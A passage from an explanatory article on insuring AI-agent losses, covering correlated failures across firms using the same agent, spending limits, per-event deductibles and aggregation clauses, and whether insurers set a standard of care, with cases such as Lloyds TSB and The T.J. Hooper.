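| Most likely year | About 20 bad nights | No claims at all |
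| Money needed to pay every claim in 99 years out of 100 | About $42 million (31 bad nights) | $1.35 billion |

If the risks were independent, the insurer could charge each wholesaler $27,000 plus a margin and keep a modest reserve, and its business would become more predictable as it sold more policies. If the wholesalers use identical copies of an agent, the copies can all fail on the same night, and the insurer would need 50 years of the same premiums to cover the losses. Each additional policy would then increase the amount it could lose at once.

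Real customers are somewhere in between, because they share a model but have different data and permissions. If only 100 of the 1,000 used the same AI agent, its failure would cost $135 million, more than three times the reserve for independent risks.

CSIS argues that this makes AI harder to insure than cyber risk, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. But CSIS also cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty update disabled computers at many companies at once, so the two risks may differ only in degree. CSIS proposes a government backstop for extreme losses, like those for nuclear accidents and terrorism, but concedes that a model defect spread across thousands of businesses would be harder to certify than an accident at a known power plant.

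A preset stop would help more immediately. If it limited each wholesaler's loss to $51,000, a simultaneous failure at all 1,000 wholesalers would cost $51 million instead of $1.35 billion. An insurer should therefore care greatly whether one update could disable every stop.

### One event or 900

Most policies have a deductible, the first part of a loss that the policyholder pays itself. If it applies to each event, the wholesaler's recovery depends on how the policy counts. Suppose that a policy does cover the 900 overpayments of $1,500, with a limit high enough not to matter:

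| Deductible per event | Insurer pays if there was one event | Insurer pays if there were 900 |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $1,349,500 | $900,000 |
| $1,000 | $1,349,000 | $450,000 |
| $10,000 | $1,340,000 | $0 |

A policyholder is sometimes better off if its losses count as several events instead of one. If each loss is far above the deductible and the policy limits what it pays per event, the policyholder may receive several payments, up to any yearly maximum.

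An aggregation clause usually determines whether separate losses count as one. If the clause combines all losses from one "originating cause", the misread price feed would probably count as that cause. If it combines only losses from the same "act or omission", which is narrower, the insurer could argue that every order was a separate act.

*Lloyds TSB v Lloyds Bank Group Insurance* (2003) shows how expensive the difference can be. A bank had paid more than £125 million to about 22,000 customers to whom its staff had mis-sold pensions. No claim exceeded £35,000, and the deductible was £1 million per claim. The bank argued that its failure to train staff connected all the claims. The House of Lords ruled that the bank couldn't combine them to get past the deductible, because the clause required a single act or omission, or a related series of them, and the bank was liable for a separate failure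 to advise each customer properly.

With an AI agent, the number of causes can depend on how the error happened. If the agent misread the feed once and stored the wrong price, there is one obvious cause, but if it misread the feed separately before each order, the insurer has a better argument that there were 900. The parties may be able to tell from the log which happened, but a buyer can avoid the dispute with wording that treats all losses from the same AI agent and the same kind of error within, say, 72 hours as one event. Reinsurance contracts for storms have long used similar time limits.

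### Whether insurers are setting a standard of care

Insurers have shaped safety practice before. American fire insurers founded the body that writes model fire codes, and car insurers funded the crash tests that influence vehicle design. CSIS argues that insurance is now the most important practical regulator of American AI use, although insurers mostly exert this influence by withdrawing cover rather than requiring precautions.

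There is still little evidence on which to base a standard of care. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025, it found that underwriters collected little data on how their customers used AI. An insurer that doesn't know whether a customer runs an AI agent can hardly require the agent to have a spending limit. Existing security checklists may not help much either. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), an interview with Erin Kenneally, reports that standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company aims to supply underwriters with better evidence.

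Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. CSIS discusses a 2025 study by two American academics, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Schwarcz, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while their security requirements stayed shallow and poorly enforced. CSIS replies that insurers lacked reliable audits and shared incident data, and that AI insurance could work better with both. That is plausible, but neither exists yet on the scale AI insurance would need.

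Even a widespread underwriting condition wouldn't bind a court. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them. He reasoned that an industry's usual practice wasn't conclusive because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A claimant could use a routine insurer requirement for spending limits as good evidence that limits were practical and affordable, but a deployer could be negligent for not having one even if insurers didn't routinely require it.

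Underwriting conditions can affect a deployer sooner through its own insurance. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A wholesaler that tells an insurer "a buyer reviews every order" takes a similar risk if its own log shows approvals sixteen seconds apart, which would suggest that the buyer isn't reviewing each order.
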